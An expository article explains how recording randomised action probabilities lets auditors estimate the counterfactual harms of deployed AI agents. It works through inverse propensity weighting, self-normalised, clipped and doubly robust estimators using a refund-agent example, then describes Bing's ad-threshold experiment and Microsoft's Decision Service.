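# Logged action probabilities for auditing deployed AI agents

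## The question an ordinary log cannot answer

Off-policy evaluation is a set of statistical methods that use records made under one decision rule to estimate how a different rule would have performed. Advertising companies, recommendation services and medical researchers have used it for years. The methods require a system to choose its actions partly at random and to record the probability of each choice at the time it is made. An ordinary activity log contains neither random choices nor their probabilities. This matters more now that companies let AI agents spend money and change accounts on their own, because auditors often want to know what would have happened if an agent had acted differently.

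For example, a retailer runs a customer-service agent that handles refund claims, such as for a kettle that arrived broken or a parcel with the wrong shoes. The agent either approves the refund itself or escalates the claim to an employee. Some claims are false, and the retailer finds out weeks later, when it opens the returned box and finds it empty. An auditor reviews a year of claims and asks how many wrongful payments escalation would have prevented.

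Agents of this kind are on the market. In November 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced one that verifies the order, generates the return address and issues the refund. According to Wheatley (2026), in *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now*, the agent escalates only when a refund exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or when the case needs human judgment. The same release includes tools for spotting agents that hand too many cases to people. Handoffs are easy to count, but an auditor also has to work out what a handoff would have saved.

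Such a system is a language-model agent, meaning a language model connected to tools. Ordinary software turns some of the text the model writes into actions and feeds the results back to it. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (2026) describes customer service agents as talking with users, retrieving information, following business rules and changing records in the company's systems.

The *context* is everything the agent could see when it chose: the chat, the photograph, the order history and the retailer's written rules. The *action* is to approve or to escalate. The *outcome* is whether the retailer makes a wrongful payment, which it avoids if the employee refuses a false claim. (Refusing an honest claim also does harm, and an auditor who cares about that has to record it as a further outcome.) A *policy* gives each available action a probability in each context, and a *deterministic*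 policy gives one action probability 1 in each context. The *logging policy* is the agent as it ran that year, which produced the records. The *target policy* is the rule the auditor wonders about, such as "escalate every claim". *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Douglas, Persson and Provost, 2026) uses the same two terms for recommender systems, where the attraction is that a firm can assess a new policy without deploying it.

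The auditor wants to measure *counterfactual harm*, harm that would not have happened if the system had acted differently. The number of wrongful payments is only an upper limit on this harm, because employees might have paid many of the same claims.

### Claims the agent always approves

Suppose the agent approves every claim under $200, and 400 of the 10,000 such claims in a year prove false. Escalating the claims to employees would have prevented all 400 wrongful payments if the employees caught every false claim, and none if they looked at the same photographs and paid. The log is consistent with both outcomes and every number in between, and another ten million claims handled the same way would not narrow the range.

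The auditor lacks *overlap*, the condition that the logging policy sometimes takes every action the target policy would take. Reweighting the data cannot make up for its absence. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) points out that importance weighting, the standard technique, cannot evaluate an action that had no chance of selection, and treats the deterministic logging policy as the extreme case. To evaluate "escalate every claim", for example, the auditor needs some escalated claims of every kind, but the agent need not have approved any.

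Fixed rules, such as a pre-approved refund limit, are common. Amazon Connect lets companies mix scripted steps with free-running agents, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025). *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) studies a company that uses a deterministic rule to decide which customers get a coupon. It shows that under such a rule, the informative cases are the ones near the boundary between two actions. With a $200 refund limit, for example, a $199 claim that the agent approved and a $201 claim that it escalated are nearly alike, so the auditor can compare them to learn about claims of around $200, but not about claims for $40.

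The same gap appears wherever a decision determines which outcomes can be observed, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail, where nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The payments company Stripe described a similar problem with fraud at the PyData conference. When it blocks a payment, it never learns whether the payment was fraudulent. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat proposed injecting randomness into Stripe's live system to address this.

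### Reasons the log leaves out

When an agent escalates some claims and approves others of the same recorded kind, the log at least contains both actions, but the agent had some reason for treating the claims differently. A log of amounts and product categories would miss a reason such as the need for human judgment, which is AWS's second trigger for escalation.

An ordinary log can be badly misleading when it omits details that influenced the agent's choice. Suppose 2,000 claims look identical in the log, but half came with an ordinary photograph and half with one that appeared edited, and this difference affected what the agent chose.

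| | Approved by the agent | Of these, wrongly paid | Escalated to an employee | Of these, wrongly paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photograph | 900 | 18 (2%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
| Photograph looks edited | 100 | 20 (20%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| All claims, as the log shows them | 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 1,000 | 91 (9.1%) |

Escalation to an employee halves the rate of wrongful payment on both types of claim, but an auditor who has only the bottom row would conclude that escalation more than doubles the rate.

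This is *confounding*, in which something influences both the action and the outcome, and so creates a difference between the groups that the action did not cause. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), a study of the advertising system behind the Bing search engine, illustrates it with real medical data. Of 350 patients who had open surgery for kidney stones, 78% recovered, against 83% of 350 who had a less invasive procedure. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure had the higher overall rate because doctors had used it for most of the small stones, which are easier to treat. Anyone who knows the size of each stone can split the data and correct the error, but Bottou and colleagues worry about confounders that nobody knows of.

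An AI agent differs from a doctor here because its operator can store every word and image it received. Doing so would fix the problem in the table above and is worthwhile, but it brings back the first difficulty. No two complete contexts are the same, and if the complete context determines the action, each claim could have gone only one way. Hidden reasons are no longer a problem, but the claims now lack overlap, so the auditor can compare them only by assuming that certain claims are similar enough.

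### What a recorded random draw adds

A *randomiser* is ordinary code, outside the model, that sits between the agent and the action. It draws the action from stated probabilities and records them. If it sends each of the 2,000 claims to an employee with probability one half, regardless of the photograph, the customer's tone or anything else about the claim, the approved and escalated groups each get about 500 claims with ordinary photographs and 500 with edited-looking ones. Wrongful payments then come to about 110 of the 1,000 approved claims and 55 of the 1,000 escalated. The halving is visible in the raw totals even though the log still omits the photographs. For Bottou and colleagues, the whole merit of randomising is that the draw is independent of every possible confounder, including the ones nobody has thought of.

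Few retailers would decide refunds by tossing a fair coin, and they would not have to. The probabilities can vary from claim to claim provided that the log records them. Say the agent's suspicion sets the odds, so that the randomiser escalates ordinary-looking claims one time in ten and suspicious ones every second time. The escalated pile then holds roughly 100 ordinary claims and 500 suspicious ones, and its raw total is confounded again. The recorded probabilities undo the damage. A claim escalated at one in ten stands for ten claims like it, and a claim escalated at one in two stands for two, so the 600 records stand for all 2,000. Employees wrongly pay one of the 100 and 50 of the 500. Counted by what they stand for, those payments come to 10 plus 100, or 110 wrongful payments if employees had handled everything. The same arithmetic on the approved pile gives 220 if the agent had approved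 everything. Nobody had to know about the photographs to get there. (The figure of 10 rests on a single payment, though, which is a warning about how shaky such estimates become when the probabilities are small.)

A complete record holds the context, the actions that were available, the action taken, its probability, and the outcome once it arrives. For example, a record might show that a customer reported an $85 kettle broken, with the chat and photograph attached; that the agent could approve or escalate the claim; that it approved, with probability 0.9; and that the returned box was found to be empty 41 days later. The record needs the available actions because some claims may have to go to an employee whatever the agent's view, and the auditor cannot evaluate approval for those claims. The probability has to come from the randomiser at the time of the draw, because anyone who reconstructs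 it afterwards is guessing at the agent's reasons, which the draw was meant to avoid. The auditor needs the context to apply a target policy to the record. If the photographs are missing, the auditor can still evaluate "escalate every claim" without bias, but cannot evaluate "escalate claims with edited photographs", because the log doesn't show which claims that rule would have escalated.

### Reweighting old records and re-running the system

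Counting one record as ten and another as two is called *reweighting*, and it uses only what already happened. The alternative is *re-running*, which means having the target policy produce new behaviour and then observing or scoring it. Re-running is often easy for AI systems, and much of auditing depends on it. Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that auditors should at least be able to send a system inputs of their choice and see its outputs, partly because this lets them test situations that have not yet arisen.

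Re-running last year's refund claims through a stricter agent shows the auditor which claims it would escalate, but not what the employee would have decided, or whether a customer with a false claim would have dropped it on hearing that a person would look. According to Bottou and colleagues, replaying old data works when the analyst knows every link between the point of change and the point of measurement. An image classifier meets this condition because the correct label is in the data set and the penalty for an error is a known formula. In the refund case, the payout also depends on how the employee and the customer respond to the agent's choice, which the auditor doesn't know.

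When an agent's environment is software, an analyst can return it to an earlier state and try a different action. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) restores the state of an agent's tools at a chosen step, then continues once with the action the agent took and once with an alternative. The saved state has to reproduce the environment exactly. An analyst can restore an order database this way, but not a customer who received $85 in March and has since spent it, or an employee who has already seen the claim.

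Developers who want to re-run such cases anyway replace the customer with a second language model, as *τ-bench* (2024), a widely used test of service agents, does. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared these simulated customers with real people in four countries, who worked through 18 of the τ-bench retail tasks with the same agent, built on OpenAI's older GPT-4o model. On tasks where the agent had failed every time with simulated customers, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, it succeeded 39% of the time with Americans. Some of that gap is probably chance, because the difficulty levels came from only five simulated runs per task. But across all 115 retail tasks, changing only the model that simulated the customer also moved the agent's success rate, from 67% to 76%. The simulation was also a poorer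 guide for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. Newer models may well imitate customers better, but an auditor would still need data from real customers to find out. The people in this study were also cooperating with researchers, and none was trying to get money by falsely claiming that a kettle had broken.

### Agents that already behave at random

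Language models also add randomness, because they normally draw each next fragment of text from a probability distribution. The same agent can therefore handle the same request differently on different days. In the five trial runs that Seshadri and colleagues used to grade their tasks, many tasks succeeded in some runs and failed in others. The software computes the probabilities as it writes. On this view, a deployed agent is already conducting a randomised experiment, and auditors need only ask the operator to save probabilities that it now discards.

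The idea takes more work than it appears to, because many different texts can lead to the same refund and the probability of the action is a sum over all of them, as *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains. A regulator who wanted dependable numbers would probably have to ask for a separate randomiser at decisions such as whether to approve or escalate.

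Would a duty to randomise and log in this way let auditors estimate the counterfactual harms of deployed agents, and what burdens would it impose? At the refund desk, one in ten honest customers would wait for an employee's review that adds little. To let an auditor study approvals, the retailer would have to keep paying some claims that it has good reason to doubt. More generally, Douglas and colleagues note that the more a system concentrates on the actions with the highest reward, the greater the risk that its log contains no information about the actions a different policy would take.

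## Estimating outcomes from logged probabilities

Suppose the refund agent handles 10,000 claims in a year, and a randomiser approves each claim with probability 0.9 and escalates it with probability 0.1. The agent approves 9,000 claims, and 180 of them (2%) are wrongful payments. It escalates the other 1,000, and employees wrongly pay 5 of those (0.5%). The auditor wants to estimate the rate of wrongful payment under the target policy "escalate every claim".

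The reweighting described above is a case of *inverse propensity weighting*, which multiplies each record's outcome by an importance weight and averages the results over all the records. The importance weight is the target policy's probability of the recorded action divided by the logging policy's probability of that action. An escalated claim has a weight of 1/0.1, or 10. An approved claim has a weight of 0/0.9, or 0, because the target policy never approves anything. If a wrongful payment counts as 1 and any other outcome as 0, the estimate is 5 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.5%.

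That is the same as the raw rate among escalated claims, because every claim had the same chance of escalation. The weights matter when the chances differ from claim to claim, or when the target policy mixes actions. Under the policy "escalate a random half of all claims", escalated claims have a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, and approved claims have a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. The weighted payments come to 25 plus 100, so the estimate is 125 in 10,000, or 1.25%. This is halfway between 0.5% and 2%, as expected when half the claims are escalated.

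### Why the estimate is unbiased

Write x for the context, a for the action and y for the outcome. The logging policy takes action a with probability μ(a | x), and the target policy would take it with probability π(a | x). The average outcome of taking action a in context x is q(x, a), which nobody knows. With n records, the estimator is

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ yᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ | xᵢ)

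An estimator is *unbiased* if its estimates would average out to the true value over many repetitions of the same year. Two lines show that this one is. In any context x, the weighted outcome has the average

E[w y | x] = Σₐ μ(a | x) × [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] × q(x, a)

= Σₐ π(a | x) × q(x, a)

The μ's cancel, leaving the average outcome the target policy would produce in that context. Averaging over contexts gives the figure for the whole year.

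The derivation holds for any q, which is the method's main attraction. It does require overlap, because an action with μ = 0 never appears in the log and drops out of the first line. The logged probabilities must also be the true ones, and the contexts must stay the same under the target policy. The contexts would change if, for example, the prospect of review by a person deterred customers from making false claims.

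The idea comes from survey sampling. *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe* (Horvitz and Thompson, 1952) presents a general technique for samples in which some members of the population are more likely to be selected than others. For example, a survey might be more likely to interview a farm household than a city one. The escalated claims are also a sample, drawn from the year's 10,000 claims.

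Kang and Schafer (2008) point out in *Demystifying Double Robustness* that the original method took its selection probabilities from a known survey design. Later researchers applied the same weights to data with unplanned gaps, such as unanswered questionnaires, and had to estimate the probabilities. Kang and Schafer warn that small mistakes in estimating a probability near zero become large errors in the weight. A log from a randomiser avoids this problem because it records the actual probabilities.

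### How precise the estimate is

Five wrongful payments are not many, and another year with the same agent might have produced three or eight. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the *standard error*, the typical distance between an unbiased estimate and the truth. For "escalate every claim", the variance of a single weighted outcome is 0.005/0.1 − 0.005², or about 0.05. Dividing by 10,000 records and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 0.22 percentage points. (With so few events this is only a rough guide. An exact 95% interval for 5 payments in 1,000 claims runs from about 0.16% to 1.16%.)

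The auditor usually cares more about the difference between two policies. Approving every claim would have led to wrongful payments on 180/0.9/10,000, or 2%, of claims, and escalating every claim would have reduced that rate by 1.5 points. The standard error of this difference is about 0.27 points, so the true reduction is probably between 1 and 2 points, or 100 to 200 payments a year. The deployed agent's decisions led to 185 wrongful payments, including 5 made by employees, compared with an estimated 50 if it had escalated everything. Its counterfactual harm relative to that policy is therefore about 135 payments.

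If the retailer cuts the probability of escalation to 0.01 to save money, the agent escalates about 100 claims, each with a weight of 100. The standard error for "escalate every claim" rises to about 0.71 points, which is more than the 0.5% being estimated. In about 61% of such years, employees would make no wrongful payments on escalated claims, and the estimate would be zero. In about 30% of years they would make one, and the estimate would be 1%. The estimates average 0.5% over many years, so the method is still unbiased, but the auditor has only one year of data. The retailer would need about 100,000 claims to bring the standard error back down to 0.22 points.

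*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) gives the general rule for a Microsoft system that logs random choices in this way. If every action has at least probability ε and there are N records, the error shrinks with the square root of εN, so cutting ε tenfold reduces precision as much as discarding nine-tenths of the log. The same log can be used to evaluate many target policies, including ones nobody had thought of when the data was collected. The error bound that holds for all of them grows only with the logarithm of their number. An ordinary experiment that compares live versions needs a separate share of the traffic for each new policy.

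A common summary of how much information a weighted log contains is the *effective sample size*:

effective sample size = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

For "escalate every claim", the effective sample size is 10,000² / (1,000 × 10²) = 1,000 when the logged probability of escalation is 0.1, and 100 when it is 0.01. For "escalate a random half", which uses all the records but weights them unequally, it is 3,600 when the logged probability is 0.1.

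The formula is easy to compute, but it can make an estimate seem more reliable than it is. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced it to a 1992 technical report that left out the last steps of the derivation, and concluded that its approximations are too loose for it to be a reasonable estimate of what it is supposed to measure. Its value can never fall below 1, even when the true variance is infinite. It also doesn't depend on the outcome, so the same weights can give a good estimate of one quantity and a very bad estimate of another. This matters for audits because a thousand effective records measure an outcome that occurs half the time to within about 1.6 percentage points, or 3% of its value, but leave the rate of wrongful payment uncertain by nearly half its value.

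### Self-normalised weights

The number of claims the randomiser escalates also varies by chance. Suppose it escalates 1,050 claims instead of 1,000, and 1,045 of them end without a wrongful payment. The auditor's estimate of the share of claims that would have ended well is then 1,045 × 10 / 10,000, or 104.5%, which is impossible.

*Self-normalised* weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of records. Here the sum is 10,500, and the estimate is 99.5%. Because the estimate is a weighted average of the recorded outcomes, it always falls within their range. Plain weighting can give estimates outside that range, and *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (2026) cites this as one reason plain weighting remains hard to use.

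How much self-normalising improves precision depends on how the auditor codes the outcome. For the share of claims that end well, it cuts the standard error from about 3 points to 0.22, because it removes the effect of escalating a few more or fewer claims than expected. For the share that end badly, it makes almost no difference, since most records contribute zero either way. Self-normalising also introduces a small bias, because the estimate is now a ratio of two random quantities. This bias is inversely proportional to the number of records, so it shrinks faster than the standard error and rarely matters in a large log.

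Self-normalising is the standard choice, but it is not always the best one. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied an alternative that subtracts a fixed baseline β from every outcome, weights what is left, and adds β back at the end:

estimate = β + (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ (yᵢ − β)

They proved that in large samples, self-normalising is equivalent to setting β to the target policy's true average outcome. The best β is the covariance of w and wy divided by the variance of w, and it performs at least as well as self-normalising. The two values of β are equal in the refund example because every claim has the same chance of escalation. They differ when the probabilities vary and large weights occur with unusual outcomes. For very small samples, Jeunen and Gupta still regard self-normalising as a stable default.

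### Clipped weights

In practice the probabilities vary. Suppose that 1,000 of the 10,000 claims come from long-standing customers, whom the retailer is reluctant to bother. The randomiser escalates these claims with probability 0.01 and all others with probability 0.1. It escalates about 900 ordinary claims with a weight of 10 each, and about 10 claims from long-standing customers with a weight of 100 each. Those 10 records account for more than half of the sum of squared weights, and the effective sample size falls to 526. If the wrongful payment rate under escalation is 0.5% for both groups, the standard error is 0.31 percentage points.

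*Clipping* reduces the standard error by setting a maximum weight. With a cap of 20, the standard error falls to 0.22 percentage points. The 10 long-standing customers now stand for only 200 claims instead of 1,000, so the estimate averages 0.46% instead of 0.5%. The bias is larger if employees tend to trust long-standing customers and wrongly pay more of their claims. If they wrongly pay 5% of these claims, the true overall rate is 0.95%, but the clipped estimate averages 0.55%. This error would be hard to detect from the log, because in about six years out of ten the escalated claims from these customers would include no wrongful payment.

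When the outcome is a harm, clipping always lowers the estimate on average, and underestimating harm is the worse error for an auditor. *Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (2025) shows that the size of this bias depends on both the cap and the variance of the weights, since the cap has little effect when large weights are rare.

Bottou and colleagues use a harsher version of clipping that drops every record whose weight exceeds the maximum, and they bound the resulting error. If outcomes lie between 0 and M, the dropped records would have added at least 0 and at most M times the missing share of the weight to the average. In the example, dropping the long-standing customers gives an estimate of 0.45% with 10% of the weight missing, so the true figure lies between 0.45% and 10.45%, before allowing for sampling error.

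A range like that is of little use on its own, but it shows why the estimate is uncertain. Bottou and colleagues calculate separate intervals for the uncertainty from too few records and from too little exploration. Collecting more data in the same way can narrow the first interval but will not help much with the second, which requires the operator to randomise differently. Bottou and colleagues usually set the maximum weight at the fifth-largest in the data. They admit that this departs from the theory, which requires the analyst to choose the maximum before seeing the data. An auditor should probably insist on that requirement, because an analyst who has seen the data can choose a maximum that gives the result they want.

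### Predicting the outcomes that nobody saw

An auditor could also fit an *outcome model*, a statistical prediction of the outcome of any action in any context, and write m(x, a) for its prediction. The *direct method* applies the model to every claim, as if the target policy had handled it:

estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a | xᵢ) m(xᵢ, a)

The direct method uses no weights, so its estimates usually vary much less than weighted ones. The model can also predict outcomes for actions that never appear in the log. However, any error in the model carries over to the estimate. If the model predicts a 1% rate of wrongful payment for escalated claims when the true rate is 0.5%, the direct method returns 1%, and ten times as many claims will not correct this if the model has the wrong form. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* that analysts typically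 fit the model without regard to the target policy, so it may be most accurate on cases that matter little to the estimate. For example, nine-tenths of the refund log consists of approvals, so a model with a good overall fit could still be poor on escalations.

The *doubly robust estimator* starts from the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. In the formula, m(xᵢ, π) stands for the model's average prediction under the target policy, which is the inner sum above:

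estimate = (1/n) Σᵢ [ m(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ (yᵢ − m(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

In the original refund example, with escalation at 0.1 throughout, the wrong model contributes 1% to the estimate. It predicts 10 wrongful payments among the 1,000 escalated claims, but only 5 occurred. Multiplying the shortfall of 5 by the weight of 10 and dividing by 10,000 gives a correction of −0.5 percentage points. This brings the estimate to the correct value of 0.5%.

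The analyst should fit the model on different records from those used for the correction. Otherwise the model will already be fitted to the outcomes used to detect its errors.

Dudík and colleagues tested all three estimators on nine public data sets for classification tasks, such as recognising letters and digits. They simulated a system that picks a label at random and learns only whether that label was right. Because the full data contain the correct labels, they could compare each estimate with the classifier's true error rate. Across 500 repetitions on each data set, the direct method with a simple linear model was badly biased. Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimator were right on average, and the doubly robust estimates had the smaller overall error.

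Rare harms leave less room for this kind of gain. A model that correctly predicts 0.5% for every escalated claim leaves the standard error at about 0.22 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from which few claims go wrong. If a much better model could identify the 1% of claims in which escalation leads to a wrongful payment half the time, and could tell that the rest are safe, the standard error would still be 0.17 points. Dudík and colleagues' variance formula shows that a better model reduces only the variance caused by its own errors. The variance from randomness in the outcomes remains, and the weights still multiply it.

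*Off-policy Learning in Theory and in the Wild* presents a result by Wang, Agarwal and Dudík that limits how much a better estimator can help. When contexts are rich and varied and the analyst can assume nothing about outcomes except a limit on their size and spread, no estimator can improve on plain inverse propensity weighting by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Refund claims with chats and photographs are rich contexts, so any large improvement has to come from knowing more about outcomes or randomising more.

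Wang's proposal, SWITCH, uses the weighted records where the weights are small and the outcome model where they are large. *Offline Policy Learning with Weight Clipping and Heaviside Composite Optimization* (2026) combines the same switch with the doubly robust estimator, and sets the threshold by minimising an upper bound on the combined error from bias and variance. Both are sensible ways to reduce overall error, but for the long-standing customers in the clipping example, the estimate would depend only on the model's prediction. An audit report should state what share of its estimate comes from such predictions.

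### When the model or the log is wrong

The estimator is called "doubly" robust because it also works when the outcome model is good but the logged probabilities are wrong. Suppose a software fault makes the log record 0.2 for every escalation when the true probability was 0.1. Every weight is then 5 instead of 10, and plain weighting gives 0.25%, half the true rate. If the outcome model correctly predicts a rate of 0.5%, it predicts 5 wrongful payments among the 1,000 escalated claims, which matches the 5 in the log. The correction is therefore zero, and the doubly robust estimate stays at 0.5% whatever the weights are.

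If the model and the logged probabilities are both wrong, the estimate is no longer protected from bias. The model contributes 1%, the correction is 5 × (5 − 10) / 10,000, or −0.25 percentage points, and the estimate is 0.75%.

| Estimate for "escalate every claim" (truth: 0.5%) | Both right | Model predicts 1% | Log records 0.2 | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.25% | 0.25% |
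| Direct method | 0.5% | 1% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Doubly robust | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.75% |

Dudík and colleagues proved that the bias of the doubly robust estimate is the average, over contexts and actions, of the model's error times the relative error in the probability, 1 − μ/μ′, where μ is the true probability and μ′ is the recorded one. In the last column this is 0.5 points times one half, or 0.25 points. Two small errors therefore produce a very small bias. But the relative error can be arbitrarily large when the recorded probability is too low. If the log recorded 0.02 instead of 0.1, each weight would be 50, the correction would be −2.5 points, and the doubly robust estimate would be −1.5%, which is less accurate than the faulty model's own estimate.

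Statisticians disagree about how often both models are wrong. Kang and Schafer quote Bang and Robins's argument that analysts should routinely use doubly robust estimators because they offer two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested this with simulated data in which half the outcomes were missing. They gave the analyst distorted versions of the four variables that affected both the outcomes and which of them were missing. The resulting models were wrong but seemed to fit well. In one typical sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model. Kang and Schafer concluded that, at least in some settings, "two wrong models are not better than one", after none of the doubly robust methods they tried beat a simple regression on the same data.

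The analyst in that simulation had to estimate the probabilities. With a randomiser there should be nothing to estimate, a situation that Dudík and colleagues call "perfect logging", and the outcome model's main job is then to reduce variance. What remains is the risk of a faulty or dishonest log. One simple check is that the weights for any target policy should average about 1 when there is overlap. With the faulty 0.2 they average 0.5, which gives the error away. (Self-normalising would even repair the estimate in this case, because a mistake that affects all the weights equally cancels out. A mistake that varies from claim to claim does not.)

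### Claims with no data on one of the actions

Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 claims involve gift cards, and the agent always approved these. The randomiser escalated the other 8,000 with probability 0.1 as before, and employees wrongly paid 4 of the 800 escalated claims. For "escalate every claim", plain weighting gives 4 × 10 / 10,000, or 0.4%, which in effect assumes that employees would never wrongly pay a gift-card claim. Self-normalising gives 0.5%, which in effect assumes that gift-card claims are like all the others. The log supports neither assumption. The only sign of the problem is that the weights average 0.8 instead of about 1.

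Bottou and colleagues warn against self-normalising in this situation. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that searching for the policy with the best self-normalised estimate can favour policies far from the data. Moving a policy away from the data makes the sum of the weights smaller, and dividing by a smaller sum makes the policy look better. For example, a retailer's search for a policy with high customer satisfaction would favour the policies with the least data in the log.

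For the gift-card claims, as for the claims under $200 that the agent always approved, the log can establish only a range. The gift-card claims could add anything from 0 to 20 percentage points, so the rate for all claims lies between 0.4% and 20.4%. A doubly robust estimator would return a single number, but the gift-card part of it would be based entirely on predictions. In *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints*, Li's (2026) study of how agents choose tools, the evaluation software reports that the data cannot determine the target policy's value if that policy might take an action that the logging policy never took.

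The auditor may still be able to compare two policies. Suppose a new rule will require the retailer to escalate all gift-card claims from next year, and the retailer has yet to decide how to handle the rest. Policy A escalates everything. Policy B escalates gift-card claims and approves the others. The wrongful payment rate lies between 0.4% and 20.4% under A and between 1.6% and 21.6% under B. These ranges overlap almost completely, but the rate is 1.2 points higher under B, subject only to sampling error. Both policies escalate gift-card claims, so whatever employees do with those claims adds the same amount to each rate and cancels out of the difference.

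Li gives the general condition. Call an action *unsupported* in a context if the logging policy never takes it there, and suppose that outcomes lie between l and u. The data determine the difference between two policies exactly when the policies give every unsupported action the same probability. Otherwise the difference lies in a range of width

W = (u − l) × E[ Σ |π₁(a | x) − π₂(a | x)| ]

where the sum covers the unsupported actions in context x, and E averages over contexts. The proof gives each unknown average outcome its lowest or highest possible value, whichever moves the difference further in one direction, and then does the reverse. No recorded data could contradict either choice, so the range cannot be any narrower without further assumptions.

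For example, policy C matches A except that it approves gift-card claims under $50, which make up 5% of all claims. A and C therefore disagree about an unsupported action, escalation, in 5% of contexts. The outcome, whether a wrongful payment occurred, ranges from 0 to 1, so the width is 1 × 0.05 × 1, or 5 percentage points.

Knowing how harm arises can make these ranges much narrower. An employee can wrongly pay a claim only if the claim is false, and the retailer knows how many of the gift-card claims it paid were false. If 2% were false, and if customers would have made the same claims whether or not they were escalated, then u for escalated gift-card claims is 0.02 instead of 1. The range for "escalate every claim" narrows from 0.4%–20.4% to 0.4%–0.8%. If the same 2% holds for the claims under $50, the range for the difference between A and C narrows from 5 points to 0.1 points.

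## What advertising and recommendation systems built

Internet companies began to randomise their own decisions partly because live experiments were slow. Bottou and colleagues report that a live test of one change to Bing's advertising system required a finished implementation and typically took a couple of months. Engineers could instead use one log with recorded probabilities to estimate the effects of many changes. Bottou and colleagues checked on live traffic whether such estimates were accurate.

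### Random thresholds at Bing

Bing showed some ads above the search results, where people notice them, and others in a sidebar. To appear at the top, an ad needed a score above a threshold. The score was roughly the advertiser's bid multiplied by the predicted chance of a click. Bottou and colleagues wanted to know how the number of top ads, clicks and revenue per page would change if every threshold were higher or lower.

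For five weeks, they multiplied the thresholds on a random share of pages by a random number, drawn afresh for each page from a log-normal distribution. The multipliers averaged 1, and 95% fell between 0.52 and 1.74. The log covered 22 million result pages. To estimate the effect of a different setting, they weighted each page by the probability density of its multiplier under the new setting divided by its density under the old one. This is the usual importance weight, applied to a continuous quantity instead of a list of actions.

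Over the same five weeks, a second, equally sized group of pages ran with thresholds cut by about 18%. The estimates from the randomised log closely matched this group's results on all three measures. A third group ran without the random multipliers. Compared with this third group, the randomised pages carried slightly more top ads, a statistically significant difference, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly.

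This is good evidence that the reweighting works, but only for immediate effects. Bing assigned pages to the groups without regard to who was searching, so someone who saw extra ads on one page would probably see the usual number on the next. Neither the estimates nor the live check could capture the effects of users gradually learning to ignore ads or advertisers changing their bids.

The estimates were also precise only for thresholds near those Bing had tried. A retailer could copy the design by applying the same random multiplier to its $200 refund limit. The limit would then fall between $104 and $348 for 95% of claims, so the log would contain many escalated $150 claims but almost no escalated $40 claims.

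Bottou and colleagues considerably widened the range of thresholds they could evaluate from the same data by calculating weights from the ads shown rather than from the threshold multiplier. Users see the ads but not the threshold, so two thresholds that produce the same ads also produce the same clicks. Suppose a page would have looked the same under any multiplier from 0.8 to 1.3, and the target policy is the 18% cut. Weights calculated from the multiplier run from about 1.19 at the bottom of that range to 0.41 at the top, although the user would have seen no difference. Weighting by the visible ads gives 0.75 throughout, which is the chance of a multiplier in that range under the new setting (0.43) divided by the chance under the old one (0.57). This method requires software that can work out which other thresholds would have produced the same page.

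### Microsoft's Decision Service

The Bing experiment randomised one part of one system. Agarwal and colleagues built the Decision Service so that any application could randomise and log its choices through the same software. Its largest user was the MSN homepage, which had to choose an article for the most prominent position each time a reader arrived.

The service first computes a probability for every available article, and then a single piece of code draws one. That code seeds its random number generator with the event and application identifiers and records which version of the model was running. With this information, an engineer can repeat the draw later and get the same article. Agarwal and colleagues relied on this heavily for debugging, because they could replay a live run and find where the replay diverged from the original.

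When the service draws an action, it logs the context, the action and its probability under the event's identifier. Any click arrives later by a separate route, and another component matches it to the decision. This component waits the same length of time for every article, ten minutes at MSN, and records the article as not clicked if no click has arrived by then. A learning program trains on the completed records, and MSN's servers received an updated model every five minutes.

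MSN set the exploration rate at 33%, so in a third of decisions the service picked uniformly at random from the available articles, and otherwise it used its current best guess. With 20 articles, for example, each would have a probability of at least 1.65%, so no importance weight could exceed about 61. In a live two-week comparison with the order chosen by MSN's editors, the service raised the click rate by more than 25% on one segment of the page and by 5.3% on another segment with ten times the traffic. Readers visited as often and stayed as long as before. MSN made the service its default for logged-in readers in early 2016.

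A third is a lot of randomness, yet the service still outperformed the editors. MSN risked little, because a badly chosen article lost it little more than a click and the editors had already selected every article in the pool. A refund desk that approved or escalated a third of its claims at random would lose money and waste customers' time.

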